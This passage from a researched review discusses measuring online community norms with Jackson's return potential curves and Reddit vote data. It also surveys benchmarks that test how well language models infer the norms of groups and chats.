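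An experiment with real votes could give stronger evidence of a trait's effect on approval. Goyal and colleagues rule out altering people's posts, which they consider unethical or unrealistic, but suggest giving randomly chosen users advice on how to write. If a subreddit showed a random half of its members a tip about writing plainly just before they posted, any difference in average scores between the two halves would be due to the tip. Some members would ignore it, so the experiment would need many posts. It would also work only for traits that a community is willing to encourage, so it could rarely be used to test rudeness.

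## Drawing and reading a curve of group approval

Predicting a score for each of a comment's five rewrites shows how approval changes as a trait increases. Plotting approval against the trait gives a return potential curve, which the psychologist Jay Jackson developed in the 1950s and 1960s for questionnaires. The curve can show how much of a trait a group wants and how much it will tolerate. With ratings from individual members, a researcher can also work out how much those members agree.

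### Jackson's questionnaire

In *A Conceptual and Measurement Model for Norms and Roles* (1963), a draft of his 1966 article, Jackson defines a norm by how much others would approve or disapprove of each possible behaviour in a given situation. He represents this as a curve. The horizontal axis runs from one extreme of behaviour to the other, and the vertical axis, the "return", runs from strong disapproval through indifference to strong approval. The return is "potential" because the curve describes how others would react to a behaviour before anybody has acted.

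Jackson used the method to study authority in four state mental hospitals. In one situation, a patient asks to go home with his visiting wife for three days. Staff of every rank read about the request and rated six possible responses by the psychiatrist, each more authoritative than the last, on a nine-point scale of approval. The average rating of each response gives the height of the curve at that point.

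Respondents reported how they themselves would feel, so these averages describe personal normative beliefs rather than normative expectations as Bicchieri defines them. In a study of telephone company offices, Jackson also had employees estimate how others would feel. These estimates give a second curve, which is closer to normative expectations. If the two curves differ, members are misjudging how others feel, as in pluralistic ignorance.

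### Measures taken from the curve

Suppose that members of a subreddit rate five kinds of comment from −10 (strong disapproval) to +10 (strong approval), with 0 for indifference. I have invented these average ratings:

| Kind of comment | Average approval |
|---|---|
| Very toxic | −3 |
| Somewhat toxic | −1 |
| Neutral | +1 |
| Somewhat supportive | +4 |
| Very supportive | +2 |

Call the averages m₁, m₂ and so on up to mₖ, where k is the number of positions on the scale (here 5). Jackson takes four measures from them:

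- The point of maximum return is the position with the largest m. Here it is "somewhat supportive".
- The range of tolerable behaviour is the part of the scale where m is above 0. Here it runs from neutral to very supportive.
- Norm intensity is the curve's average distance from indifference in either direction, or (|m₁| + |m₂| + … + |mₖ|) / k. Here it is (3 + 1 + 1 + 4 + 2) / 5 = 11/5 = 2.2.
- The potential return difference is the sum of the positive heights minus the combined size of the negative ones. Here it is (1 + 4 + 2) − (3 + 1) = 7 − 4 = +3.

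Jackson suggests that a positive return difference across many situations may indicate a supportive climate, and a negative one a punitive climate. But the measure depends heavily on which behaviours the researcher includes, even when the group's feelings stay the same. Without the "very toxic" position, the difference in the example would be +6. Keeping that position and adding one for threats of violence, rated −8, would make it −5.

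The range of tolerable behaviour has a similar weakness. It depends on the units and extent of the scales, so Jackson found it hard to use except as a description.

### Reading an average as consensus

The fifth measure, crystallization, needs the individual ratings. At each position, one calculates the variance, which is the average squared distance between members' ratings and their mean. Jackson adds up the variances along the curve:

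D² = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₖ²

Here s² is the variance at one position. A low total means that members largely agree, so the norm is highly crystallized. Three groups of ten members could all produce the +4 for "somewhat supportive" in the example:

| Ratings by ten members | Mean | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| Ten give +4 | +4 | 0 |
| Five give +8 and five give 0 | +4 | 16 |
| Seven give +10 and three give −10 | +4 | 84 |

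The curve is the same height for all three groups. In the first, everyone mildly approves. In the second, half the members don't care. In the third, three members object as strongly as the scale allows, so it would be misleading to say that the community approves.

Agreement doesn't show that a norm exists, either. Jackson points out that people usually agree most about behaviour they regard as a personal matter, because they are all indifferent to it. He therefore looks for high intensity together with high crystallization. In *Opinions as Norms*, a telephone survey about communication, Glynn and Huge (2007) multiply the two to get what they call normative power. This works only if the measure of crystallization rises with agreement, as the inverse of the variance does.

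Linnan, LaMontagne and colleagues (2005), in *Norms and their relationship to behavior in worksite settings*, used the same measures in a survey of 2,541 employees at 16 manufacturing sites. Norms about safe work practices and smoking were the most intense and had the most normative power, and norms about healthy eating had the least. That is plausible, since careless use of a machine, unlike unhealthy eating, can injure colleagues.

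### Taking the peak for a duty

The highest point of the curve shows what a group likes best, which may be more than it expects of anyone. In the invented subreddit, members approve most of supportive comments, approve slightly of neutral ones, and object only to toxic ones. A newcomer would be wrong to infer a duty to be supportive, although being supportive would be a good way to become popular.

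Jackson identifies a duty by the strong disapproval that follows when someone fails to do it. Going beyond the duty may bring high approval. If people have a right to do something, others may approve of it only slightly, but disapproval rises steeply once someone exceeds the right. He therefore prefers to treat the whole curve as the norm, although people often use the word for the peak alone.

Nolan (2015), in *Using Jackson's Return Potential Model to Explore the Normativeness of Recycling*, surveyed students and recycling experts. Both groups approved of high levels of recycling and disapproved of low levels, but were indifferent to partial recycling, which is what most Americans do. Looking only at the curve's peak would miss this indifference and suggest that people expect one another to recycle nearly everything. Nolan argues that the lack of disapproval for partial recycling may help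 explain why people recycle less than the ideal.

### Replacing ratings with votes

Park and colleagues keep Jackson's two axes but replace ratings with predicted Reddit scores. The height of their curve therefore depends more on how many people approve than on how strongly they approve, because a vote doesn't record strength of feeling. Suppose everyone who isn't indifferent votes in each of the three groups of ten above. The comment would score 10 in the first group, 5 in the second and 4 in the third, although the average rating is +4 in all three.

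Zero also means something different. In Jackson's survey it means indifference, but Park and colleagues' curves plot how a rewrite differs from the original comment in both the trait and the predicted score. A point below zero means the rewrite would probably do worse than the original. If the original would get 20 upvotes and the rewrite 12, the rewrite is below zero even if nobody would downvote it.

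Strong disapproval is particularly hard to measure this way. Park and colleagues trained the preference predictor on the logarithm of each comment's score, but zero and negative numbers have no logarithm. They don't explain how they handled comments with such scores, which are the clearest evidence of disapproval.

Jackson also warned against defining the situation too broadly. Members of a finance subreddit may enjoy sarcasm about a company's press release but hate it in a reply to someone who has lost their savings. A single sarcasm curve for the subreddit averages these cases and might be nearly flat even if members feel strongly about both.

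The largest change is to crystallization. Reddit doesn't publish who voted which way on a comment, so nobody can calculate the variance among members from the scores. Park and colleagues divide each norm scale into equal intervals, sample comments from each interval and predict their scores. They measure crystallization as the inverse of the variance of those predictions. This shows whether comments with a similar amount of sarcasm, for example, have similar predicted scores, but not whether members agree about sarcasm.

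Crystallization calculated from the variance in scores across comments can look high when members disagree and low when they agree. Suppose every somewhat sarcastic comment in a subreddit gets 200 upvotes and 195 downvotes. Every score is 5, so the variance is zero and crystallization looks perfect, although members are almost evenly split. In another subreddit, everyone might upvote the witty sarcastic comments and downvote the weak ones. Its members agree about every comment, but the scores vary a lot, so crystallization looks low.

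Park and colleagues also measure intensity differently from Jackson. They take the average predicted score at each stretch of the scale and keep its sign, so a kind of comment that members hate gets a low intensity instead of the high one Jackson would give it. Averaged over the invented curve, their intensity would be 3/5 = 0.6 instead of 2.2.

### Comparing communities of different sizes

Raw scores are higher where more people vote. Suppose that in two subreddits, 70% of voters upvote a polite comment, 60% upvote a rude one, and the rest downvote. If 100 people vote on each comment in the first subreddit, the scores are 40 and 20. If 1,000 people vote on each in the second, the scores are 400 and 200. On a curve of raw scores, the second subreddit would seem to care ten times as much about politeness, although its members vote in the same proportions.

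Logarithms remove this difference, because 400 is twice 200 just as 40 is twice 20. Park and colleagues' predictor uses logarithms, so it avoids the simplest form of the error. This matters because their data include 49.3 million comments from r/wallstreetbets, a forum for risky share trading, but only 141,000 from r/asksciencediscussion.

Heights can still be misleading after this correction. Park and colleagues report predicted approval in standard deviations (z-scores). If they calculated these separately for each subreddit, a height of 1 represents a bigger change in subreddits where scores vary more. A predictor that has learned little from a subreddit's wording will also produce a flat curve, whatever members think. Comparing the shapes of two curves, such as where they turn downwards, is safer than comparing their heights.

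### Results from 13 subreddits

Park and colleagues give two curves as their main examples. In r/democrats, r/republican and r/libertarian, predicted approval hardly changes between neutral and formal comments, but falls steeply as comments become more casual. This resembles Jackson's curve for a right, since members may write informally up to a point and lose approval beyond it. The exact location of the peak means little on such a curve, because approval is almost equally high at several positions.

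Park and colleagues note that the result fits the subreddits' rules, including bans on trolling and spam. Those bans are weak support, since a troll can write formally and a casual comment need not be spam. The guidelines of r/libertarian better explain its stronger preference for formality, because they encourage detailed explanations and references to policy.

In the three science subreddits, predicted approval rises gradually from toxic to supportive comments. The curve is steeper in r/askscience and r/asksciencediscussion than in the parody forum r/shittyaskscience, which has weak preferences on all six scales. Members of a parody forum may well tolerate more, but the predictor's lower accuracy there could also flatten the curves. Using text alone, it ranked comments from r/shittyaskscience with 59.8% accuracy, against 62.9% for r/askscience. That lower accuracy could itself be a result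 of members caring little about tone, since the text would then contain less for a predictor to learn from.

| Topic | Other findings |
|---|---|
| Gender | r/askmen disapproves more of toxic and rude comments than r/askwomen and r/asktransgender do, and responds less to humour |
| Politics | r/democrats and r/republican have similar curves on several scales, while r/libertarian favours supportive, formal and long comments |
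| Finance | All four subreddits prefer humorous comments to serious ones and disapprove of very casual or rude ones |

Among the finance forums, r/wallstreetbets disapproved of rudeness most strongly, which is odd for a forum known for its profane jargon. Its regulars may accept swearing from one another but dislike the kind of rudeness Llama wrote into the rewrites. If so, the curve is accurate for the rewrites but not for the forum's own style of rudeness.

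Park and colleagues report contradictory results for humour in r/askscience. In the main text, the subreddit most prefers serious comments, which fits its rule against jokes. In an appendix, it has a much stronger preference for humorous comments than the other two science subreddits. A curve that is high at both ends would fit both results, but they don't describe one. They suggest that a funny comment that still follows the rules is probably a good one. The lack of deleted comments in the training data may also contribute, since the remaining jokes are probably the better ones. Until someone resolves the contradiction, the study can't show whether members of r/askscience reward humour.

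### Does reward outweigh punishment?

The potential return difference was positive in all the subreddits, so Park and colleagues conclude that communities regulate behaviour more by reward than by punishment. The gender subreddits rewarded the most and the politics subreddits the least. Park and colleagues suggest that rules against organised voting may make people in political forums upvote less.

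There are good reasons to doubt the general conclusion. The training data excluded deleted comments, even though removal is one of the harshest punishments available on a subreddit. If the researchers calculated the difference from the curves they plotted, a positive value means only that the rewrites had higher predicted scores than the originals overall. Llama's tidier prose alone could cause that. The result also depends on where each scale ends, as in the invented example.

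Comparisons between topics are somewhat safer because the same method produced all the curves. But Llama's rewrites were much less convincing in politics than in science, which could lower the predicted scores of the political rewrites and make political forums look less generous.

### An election and a breakaway forum

Park and colleagues also tracked average norm intensity in six-month periods from 2019 to 2023. In r/democrats and r/republican, it rose steeply for both humour and supportiveness around the US presidential election of November 2020, then declined until 2023. In r/libertarian, supportiveness rose over the whole period and the election had less effect.

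It isn't clear whether the change was in what people approved of or in what they wrote. Park and colleagues define intensity as average predicted approval, which would make it a change in the injunctive norm. But they also describe some subreddits as becoming more supportive or less humorous, which suggests a change in the descriptive norm.

If the measure is approval, the peak has a simpler explanation. More people probably visited political forums during the campaign, and with more people voting on comments, popular comments of every kind would get higher scores. The predictor's input included the time each comment was posted, so it could have learned this pattern. Checking whether approval also rose for serious and toxic comments would help to distinguish a change in norms from an increase in traffic.

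The other event was a split in 2021, when some members of r/wallstreetbets who disliked its culture created r/wallstreetbetsnew, which they wanted to be less toxic and more serious about trading. The new forum gradually became more supportive and less humorous, like r/stocks and r/pennystocks, while r/wallstreetbets moved in the opposite direction. This could have happened without anyone changing their mind, if the members who preferred a milder tone left for the new forum.

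A comparison of people who posted in more than one forum gives some support to this explanation. The table shows how their comments differed between forums, apparently in units of the 0-to-1 norm scales:

| Where the same people posted | Supportiveness | Humour | Formality |
|---|---|---|---|
| r/wallstreetbetsnew compared with r/wallstreetbets | +0.013 | +0.005 | +0.018 |
| r/stocks compared with r/wallstreetbets | +0.092 | −0.062 | +0.131 |
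| r/shittyaskscience compared with r/askscience | −0.308 | +0.326 | −0.274 |

People who posted in both r/wallstreetbets and the breakaway forum wrote almost identically in each, so any difference in tone between the two forums probably came mainly from people who posted in only one. By contrast, people who posted in both r/askscience and its parody wrote very differently in each. They evidently adjusted to the forum, which is better evidence of a norm than a difference between two separate groups of people. The comparison doesn't show whether they adjusted to avoid disapproval or because they went to the parody forum to joke.

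### Predicting which norms will change

Jackson expected the most conflict where feelings are strong, agreement is low and the range of tolerable behaviour is narrow. He later developed a separate measure of a group's potential for conflict in *Normative Power and Conflict Potential* (1975). Park and colleagues use their 13 subreddits to test his hypothesis that norms with high intensity and low crystallization are more likely to change.

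They measured intensity and crystallization for each part of each norm scale in 2019–2020. They then used linear regression to predict how far intensity would differ in 2021–2023. R² is the share of the variation in this change that the regression accounts for:

| Norm scale | R² with intensity alone | R² with intensity and crystallization |
|---|---|---|
| Politeness | 0.17 | 0.23 |
| Supportiveness | 0.04 | 0.10 |
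| Sarcasm | 0.13 | 0.14 |
| Humour | 0.27 | 0.28 |
| Formality | 0.17 | 0.18 |
| Verbosity | 0.09 | 0.09 |

Both measures were statistically significant predictors, but they explain little of the variation. They leave 72% unexplained even for humour, and at least 90% for supportiveness. Adding crystallization raises R² by at most 0.06. A moderator who used these measures to decide which norms needed a written rule would often choose the wrong ones.

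Regression to the mean could also produce part of this result. Park and colleagues define change as intensity at the start minus intensity at the end, so the starting value appears on both sides of the regression equation. Suppose sarcastic comments in one subreddit have a true average of 5 in both periods, but a few lucky threads raise the first average to 6. The second average will probably be near 5, which gives a change of about +1. Another subreddit with the same true average might have an unlucky first period, start at 4, and have a change of about −1. High starting values would then predict positive changes even though no norm had changed.

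Park and colleagues use signed values for both intensity and change, so the positive coefficient for intensity means that the higher a kind of comment's predicted approval was at the start, the more it tended to fall, or the less it rose. This is not quite the same as their interpretation, that stronger norms shift more. Kinds of comment that members strongly disliked had low intensity on this measure, so the regression can't show whether strong disapproval makes a norm unstable.

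Researchers could easily fix some of these problems. They could randomly split the 2019–2020 comments in half, measure starting intensity on one half and calculate the change from the other. Chance differences in the sampled comments would then no longer create a false relationship between the two. They could also use Jackson's unsigned intensity and the absolute size of the change. But his hypothesis is about disagreement between people, so testing it would still require individual members' ratings from at least two dates.

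## Testing whether a language model can recognise a community's norms

Most of the methods so far use a language model to rate, rewrite or label comments, so their results depend on how well the model understands the community. Some researchers test this understanding by asking a model to predict how a real community reacted to a comment. Others use planted norms, which they build into a test group so that they know the right answer.

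### Predicting which comments a subreddit upvoted

In *VASTU*, Goyal, Zhan and colleagues (2026) compiled a benchmark, or standard test for comparing models, from 75,000 comments in 15 subreddits, including r/askscience and r/legaladvice. Half the comments scored in the top 5% of their subreddit and half in the bottom 70%. All date from 2016 and early 2017.

The researchers asked a model whether each comment would reach the top 5% of upvotes, and it answered HIGH or LOW. They tried four prompts. One contained only the question, and each of the others added either an instruction to reason step by step, three labelled comments from the same subreddit, or Schwartz's ten values as a guide. In a separate comparison, they added the subreddit's name and description and the comment being replied to. They also trained smaller models on past votes.

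| Model | AUC (0.5 is guessing) |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini, question only | 0.53 |
| GPT-4o, question only | 0.58 |
| GPT-4o, step-by-step reasoning | 0.56 |
| GPT-4o, three examples | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o, Schwartz's values | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o, with subreddit description and preceding comment | 0.62 |
| Gemma-3-4B, fine-tuned on past votes | 0.65 |
| Gemma-3-4B, fine-tuned, with the same added context | 0.71 |
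| ModernBERT, trained separately for each subreddit | 0.74 |

ModernBERT, a small model that classifies text instead of writing it, did best. Part of its lead may come from giving each comment a probability, which usually produces a higher AUC than the one-word answers the prompted models gave. Even so, GPT-4o with no training on votes did little better than guessing.

With the plain question, the prompted models missed over 80% of the popular comments. The wording encourages this mistake. A model that took the question literally would answer LOW nearly every time, because only one Reddit comment in 20 reaches the top 5%, but half of the comments in the test did. Step-by-step reasoning and Schwartz's values reduced the misses by nearly 30 percentage points but hardly changed the AUC. They made the models more likely to answer HIGH, but not much better at telling popular comments from unpopular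 ones.

The researchers read 150 of GPT-4o's mistakes. The model often treated short comments as low-effort and swearing as unprofessional, even where members upvoted both. It dismissed inside jokes in gaming forums as irrelevant. It also made the opposite error, approving comments that sounded authoritative but were wrong or too simple for an expert forum. GPT-4o was applying a general standard of good writing that the community didn't share, as it did when it rejected highly upvoted comments in the open extraction study.

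No model could get everything right on this test, because votes also depend on timing and position, which the text doesn't reveal. A poor score therefore doesn't prove that a model can't recognise a community's norms. A single model trained on all 15 subreddits scored 0.73, almost the same as the separate models, so much of what ModernBERT learned may be what Reddit users like in general.

Some predictors of approval varied between communities. In a simpler model trained on the same data, words such as "I" and "me" raised predicted approval in advice forums and lowered it in science forums, which fits the dislike of anecdotes in r/askscience. Supportive and polite language was the strongest predictor of a popular comment in advice forums, but was linked to slightly lower popularity for comments about games, science and politics.

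GPT-4o and GPT-5-mini are also well behind the best models of late 2026. Goyal and colleagues found that the reasoning model did worst, so better reasoning alone may not close the gap. But that model was small, so we can infer little from its result about how a large reasoning model would do.

### Norms that nearly everyone knows

Models seem to do much better when the norms are widely shared. In *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms* (2025), Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues combined 37 behaviours with 15 situations to make 555 scenarios, such as laughing at a job interview. They used ratings from 555 Americans, who each judged the appropriateness of 50 scenarios from 0 to 9, and asked models to estimate the average rating of every scenario.

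GPT-4.5's estimates differed from the group's averages by a mean of 0.68 points, less than the ratings of any of the 555 people did. It still did better than 553 of them when the researchers rounded its estimates to whole numbers, like the people's ratings. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 each did better than at least 96% of the people.

However, participants said how appropriate they themselves found a behaviour, while the models estimated what the group would say. Someone who hates chewing gum on buses counts as inaccurate even if they know that most people don't mind it. Strimling and colleagues argue that people who rate a behaviour are largely reporting a norm they believe others share. If so, the comparison is reasonable, but paying people to guess the most common answer, as Krupka and Weber did, would make it fairer.

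The models also made some of the same mistakes. Americans rated reading in church 6.4 on average, probably because they thought of hymns and scripture, but GPT-4.5 rated it 2.7. Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro also rated it too low. Across all scenarios, when one model's estimate was too high or too low, the others tended to err in the same direction, so asking a second model is a weak check on the first.

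Everyday norms are easier to predict than the votes in *VASTU* for several reasons. Averaging about 40 ratings per scenario removes much of the chance variation between people, while a single comment's score can depend on whether anyone saw it. People have also written far more about how to behave at job interviews than about how to behave in r/2007scape. Finally, a local norm may contradict the general one, in which case a model that relies on the general norm will be wrong.

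A follow-up study, *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling, 2026), supports this last explanation. It tested GPT-5, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro using ratings of 150 scenarios by more than 25,000 people in 90 societies. The models' estimates varied less than half as much between societies as the real ratings did. For a typical scenario, the models also ranked the societies poorly, with average correlations of 0.23 to 0.33.

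The models did better on kissing and flirting than on ordinary behaviour such as talking or reading a newspaper, perhaps because people discuss cultural differences in kissing and flirting more openly. When the researchers named no society, the models' answers were closest to those they gave for the United States in three cases out of four, and in the fourth the United States was second closest. Asking in the local language helped a little, but none of the four models reproduced the measured difference between Algeria and Saudi Arabia, where people had answered the same Arabic questionnaire.

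A model can therefore seem to know a group's norms when it mostly knows norms that many groups share. The same weakness would make two subreddits look more alike than they are, though subreddits differ from countries. Unwritten norms about ordinary conversation would be especially hard for a model to recognise, since members may rarely mention them.

### Group chats with a planted norm

With real communities, researchers can't easily tell whether a model has missed a norm or the votes are misleading. They can avoid this problem by planting the norms themselves. *SCENE* (Jacniacki and Bilski, 2026) simulates group chats in which three or four members follow a norm that the tested model isn't told about. In one chat, members respond to bad exam results with dark jokes instead of sympathy. If the model breaks the norm, the others react in one of six ways, including silence, disapproving emoji,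 mockery and saying openly what was wrong.

Six models each took part in 1,000 chats. The main measure was how often a model backed down within three turns of a sanction, by apologising, withdrawing its message or changing its tone. Claude Opus 4.7 did so in 84.3% of cases and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 79.7%. The other four models ranged from 71.9% for Gemma 3-27B to 57.6% for Mistral Medium 3.1.

A model that apologises whenever someone seems annoyed would score well on backing down, even if it didn't understand which norm it had broken. Models backed down after 80.4% of open criticisms but only 61.4% of mocking imitations, so they may often have missed the point of the mockery. This matters when inferring norms from Reddit, because members there often object with sarcasm.

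Jacniacki and Bilski also checked whether models learned from others' examples. For Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the more examples of the norm they had seen before first breaking it, the less often they broke it afterwards (correlations of −0.33 and −0.24). The other four models showed no clear relationship. Part of the correlation could arise because some norms already match a model's default behaviour, so the model breaks them late, after seeing many examples, and seldom again. Comparing chats with and without an early example of someone breaking the norm would test for learning more directly.

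The benchmark's best feature is that its norms come in opposing pairs. For example, one group expects first names and another expects formal address. Models followed the informal norm 99.3% of the time and the formal one only 64.3%. They also did better in groups that expected written replies than in groups that expected an emoji, and better with long answers than short ones. A test with only informal groups would have made the models look almost perfect at inferring norms, even though they were mostly doing what they do by default.

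### When a hint helps

Winiarek, Bilski and Jacniacki (2026), in *LoSoNA*, tried to remove this source of false success. They wrote chat scenarios of about 27 messages in which members followed a norm two or three times, such as deflecting praise, answering yes/no questions with a single word, or naming a risk before agreeing to a plan. They discarded any scenario in which Gemini 3 Pro complied without seeing the examples, which left 38 scenarios and 22 norms.

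Each of eight models wrote the next message in the chat. The researchers drew three replies per scenario and counted the scenario as a success if at least two followed the norm. In one version of the prompt, they told the models that the conversation might contain "a repeated local pattern or norm", without saying what it was.

| Model | No hint | Told that a norm may exist |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 47.4% | 81.6% |
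| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.8% | 84.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 36.8% | 47.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 34.2% | 36.8% |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 28.9% | 36.8% |
| Gemma 3-27B | 21.1% | 31.6% |
| Mistral Medium 3.1 | 36.8% | 26.3% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 23.7% | 23.7% |
| Average | 33.2% | 46.1% |

Scores without the hint are low partly because the researchers removed the scenarios in which an ordinary polite reply would succeed. The large gains that Claude Fable 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro made with the hint are more informative. Both could evidently find most of the norms once they knew to look, so without the hint they failed mainly because they did not treat the earlier messages as guidance. Telling models to fit in with the group's tone and habits did not help on average. Telling them to find similar earlier messages and copy the pattern brought scores close to 100%, but models then no longer had to work out for themselves that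 the pattern mattered.

This is fairly encouraging for researchers who use a model to analyse a log, because they can always tell it to look for norms. But a hint can make a model report norms that aren't there. Every chat in *LoSoNA* contained a planted norm, so the test couldn't measure these false alarms. Adding chats with no planted norm, and asking models to report when they find none, would show how common false alarms are.

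### Separating an enforced norm from a habit

In most of these chats, the repeated pattern was the norm. Real communities are full of repeated patterns that nobody enforces. Suppose that 100 replies in a forum include these two behaviours:

| Behaviour | Replies with it | Average score with it | Average score without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ending with "cheers" | 80 | 12 | 12 |
| Citing a source | 80 | 12 | −3 |

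Giving a source and adding "cheers" are equally common, so both are descriptive norms in Cialdini's sense. But members react badly only when a source is missing. A model that goes by frequency would report both as rules, and a newcomer who followed its advice would add an unnecessary "cheers" to every comment. A model can distinguish the two only by looking at how members reply to comments that lack each behaviour.

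In *Reading the Room*, Wynn, Satija and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can make this distinction. Two AI members discussed exam questions with an AI newcomer. The members followed one of 48 arbitrary norms, such as including a light-bulb emoji or replacing "a" with the invented word "velmish". If the newcomer's message broke the norm, the members answered only "No response." The newcomer therefore had to learn the norm to benefit from their reasoning.

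Giving the newcomer a record of its last ten discussions was not enough. Even with Claude Sonnet, this version mostly failed to follow the norms. The researchers then added a second model that edited each of the newcomer's messages before it went out. They tried several designs:

- One edited the message to match the members' earlier messages.
- One first wrote down the rule and then applied it.
- One compared messages that got a proper answer with those that got "No response."
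- One kept track of what each member seemed to believe about the norm.

Direct editing worked best overall, with the newcomer following the norm about 61% of the time. Writing the rule down first was much less reliable. The newcomer then followed the norm 63% of the time with Gemma 4 31B as the editor, but only 12% with GPT-5 Nano and 6% with Qwen3 8B. A model may thus be able to imitate a community without being able to describe its norms correctly, and a researcher who wants a list of norms needs correct descriptions.

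In the main experiment, individual members had personal quirks that nobody enforced. The editors copied these quirks along with the norm, and the editors that followed the norm best tended to copy the most quirks. In one case the norm was to include a lightning-bolt symbol, but the editor's written rule also required a star and the words "side" and "velmish". In another, the norm was to include a star, but the editor's rule mentioned only "velmish".

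The direct editor copied the quirks partly because its prompt told it to make messages consistent with the patterns in the transcripts. The prompts for the comparing design, by contrast, asked what behaviour had led to exclusion. Attending to sanctions reduced the copying somewhat but didn't stop it.

Wynn and colleagues then gave copying a drawback by limiting messages to 200 words, telling the models about the limit, and giving members long-winded quirks such as opening with a Shakespearean sonnet. In nearly all versions, the newcomer followed the norm less and answered fewer questions correctly. With Gemma 4 31B, both measures fell by more than half. Young children copy fewer unnecessary actions when copying has a drawback, so one might have expected the models to drop the sonnets and keep the norm.

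A newcomer that copies everything also has trouble discovering which behaviours are only quirks. Its messages follow the norm as well, so they get a proper reply every time. It would have to leave out one behaviour at a time and see how members responded. A researcher with a log can't run that experiment, but can search for comments that lack just one common behaviour and compare how members reacted. Researchers still can't tell from reactions what members expect of one another. *Behavior is Not Enough* (2026), a study of norms among AI agents, argues that researchers need to measure those expectations separately.

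### Learning from what happens to others

*NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Each model moves a figure around a simple map of a place such as a café, where six to ten figures in all pursue their own goals. The place has one of 50 arbitrary norms, such as which door to leave by, and anyone who breaks it gets a red X that everybody can see. After 200 steps, the model writes down its final belief about the norm, and the researchers test it in new situations where the shortest route always breaks the norm.

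The best model completed its task without breaking the norm in 55.3% of tests. Models sometimes changed their behaviour after receiving an X themselves, but they made little use of what happened to the other figures. Further training improved their performance somewhat but hardly helped them learn from others.

This result is worrying for anyone inferring norms from discussion records, because the records contain only other people's behaviour and the reactions to it, and nobody sanctions the model reading them. The result seems to conflict with *SCENE*, where two models apparently learned from examples. But the norms in *SCENE* were familiar styles, such as dry humour or formal address, so the models only had to recognise which one the group used, whereas in *NormGym* models had to work out a rule they had never seen.

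Norms in real subreddits lie between the two. A dislike of anecdotes makes sense if you know that a forum values accuracy, but r/AskReddit's unwritten rule against citing Wikipedia is harder to guess. Models may do better with text, because moving around a map requires skills that reading comments does not, such as tracking other figures' positions.

### Predicting what people should do

Some of the errors described above probably come from how companies turn a language model into a chatbot. A base model has learned only to continue text. Developers then produce an aligned model by training it further on examples of good answers and on ratings of which answers people prefer. *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) compares 120 base models with their aligned versions on 10,050 decisions that people had made in multi-round games,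 such as bargaining over a sum of money.

The study compared the probability each model gave to a choice, such as accepting an offer, with what the person did. Base models predicted better in 213 comparisons and aligned models in 22. When both versions received the same prompt, base models still predicted better in about five times as many comparisons as aligned models, so the prompt's format can't explain the difference.

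Aligned models did better in simpler situations. They won 57 of 71 comparisons on games played only once and 62 of 90 on choices between lotteries. In the bargaining games, they won first-round comparisons 61 to 32 but lost 82 to 4 from the second round onwards. People retaliate and bluff over several rounds, but in a single round they behave more as a textbook recommends, and aligned models' predictions were also closer to the textbook.

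Shapira and colleagues explain this with a standard result about training on ratings. In the ideal case, the probability of a response x after training is:

P_aligned(x) ∝ P_base(x) × e^(r(x)/β)

Here r(x) is how highly raters score the response, and β sets how strongly training holds the model to its original probabilities. Suppose a base model correctly predicts that half of the people who have just been cheated will retaliate and half will cooperate. If raters score cooperation one point higher and β is 0.5, training multiplies the odds of cooperation by e², or about 7.4. The model then gives cooperation a probability of 88%, although only half of these people cooperate.

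"Normative" in the study's title refers to how people ought to act, according to a theory or to the raters. An aligned model has learned what its raters approve of, which may not help it find a community's injunctive norms, even though these also concern how people ought to act. Raters paid to reward helpful answers would presumably prefer the careful paragraph on natural selection to the bouncy joke, even in r/shittyaskscience. This could explain why GPT-4o undervalued swearing and inside jokes in *VASTU*.

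This evidence is indirect, though, because the study covers games rather than online communities, and it includes only open-weight models. A simple test would be to give a base model and its aligned version the same *VASTU* comments and compare the probabilities they assign to HIGH and LOW. If the base model did better, particularly on rude or frivolous comments, that would be good evidence that alignment training hides some community norms.

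### Limits of simulated groups and LLM judges

Simulated groups are simpler and more consistent than real ones. In *SCENE*, members broke their own norm in only 2.1% of chats and reacted to over 99% of the chats in which the model broke it. In real communities, moderators miss violations, members disagree, and several norms apply at once. But a subreddit provides thousands of comments as evidence, while *LoSoNA* provided two or three examples. Scores on these tests could therefore overestimate or underestimate how well a model would do on a real log.

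The members are also language models acting out a description. In *SCENE*, Gemini 3 Flash played all of them, so a group described as having "dark humour" showed that model's idea of dark humour. Another model might recognise this more easily than the humour of real friends. No real community has endorsed these norms either, so passing the test can't show that a model understands why members care about a norm.

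These tests mostly score a model's replies, so they don't separate recognising a norm from following it. A model might notice that a group never offers comfort and offer it anyway, because its training favours kindness. Asking the model to state the norm as well as reply would distinguish the two. *Reading the Room* collected written rules, which showed that the editors had misunderstood the norm as well as misapplied it.

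*SCENE* and *LoSoNA* both rely on an LLM judge, a language model that grades texts in place of a person. When Winiarek and colleagues checked 100 of the judge's decisions, they agreed with 85. The judge was too strict overall, accepting 29 replies while they accepted 38. If that is typical, the true success rates are several percentage points higher than the published ones. The judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was also one of the tested models with the largest gains. The results showed the same general pattern when Claude Opus 4.8 was the judge, but that model was also among those tested.

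Even a perfect judge of this kind would be of limited use, because it checks whether a reply complies with a planted norm that it has been given. With a real subreddit, nobody can give it the correct norm, and a judge asked whether an inferred norm is plausible would rely on its own defaults. If the model that inferred the norm shares those defaults, the two could agree and both be wrong.

Planting a norm in a real log would avoid some of these problems. A researcher could take an old subreddit archive, choose a harmless feature such as ending a comment with a question, and lower the recorded scores of most comments that have it. The text, the noise and the community's other norms would remain. A model that reported the planted norm when given the altered archive, but not when given the original, would have inferred it from the scores.

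## Checking inferred norms with community members

When a model infers a norm from a real, unaltered archive, nobody has a correct answer to compare it with. Researchers can still run three kinds of check, which people often confuse:

| Check | Question | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Labelling | Does the model describe comments as a reader would? | Two annotators judge whether a comment is really humorous |
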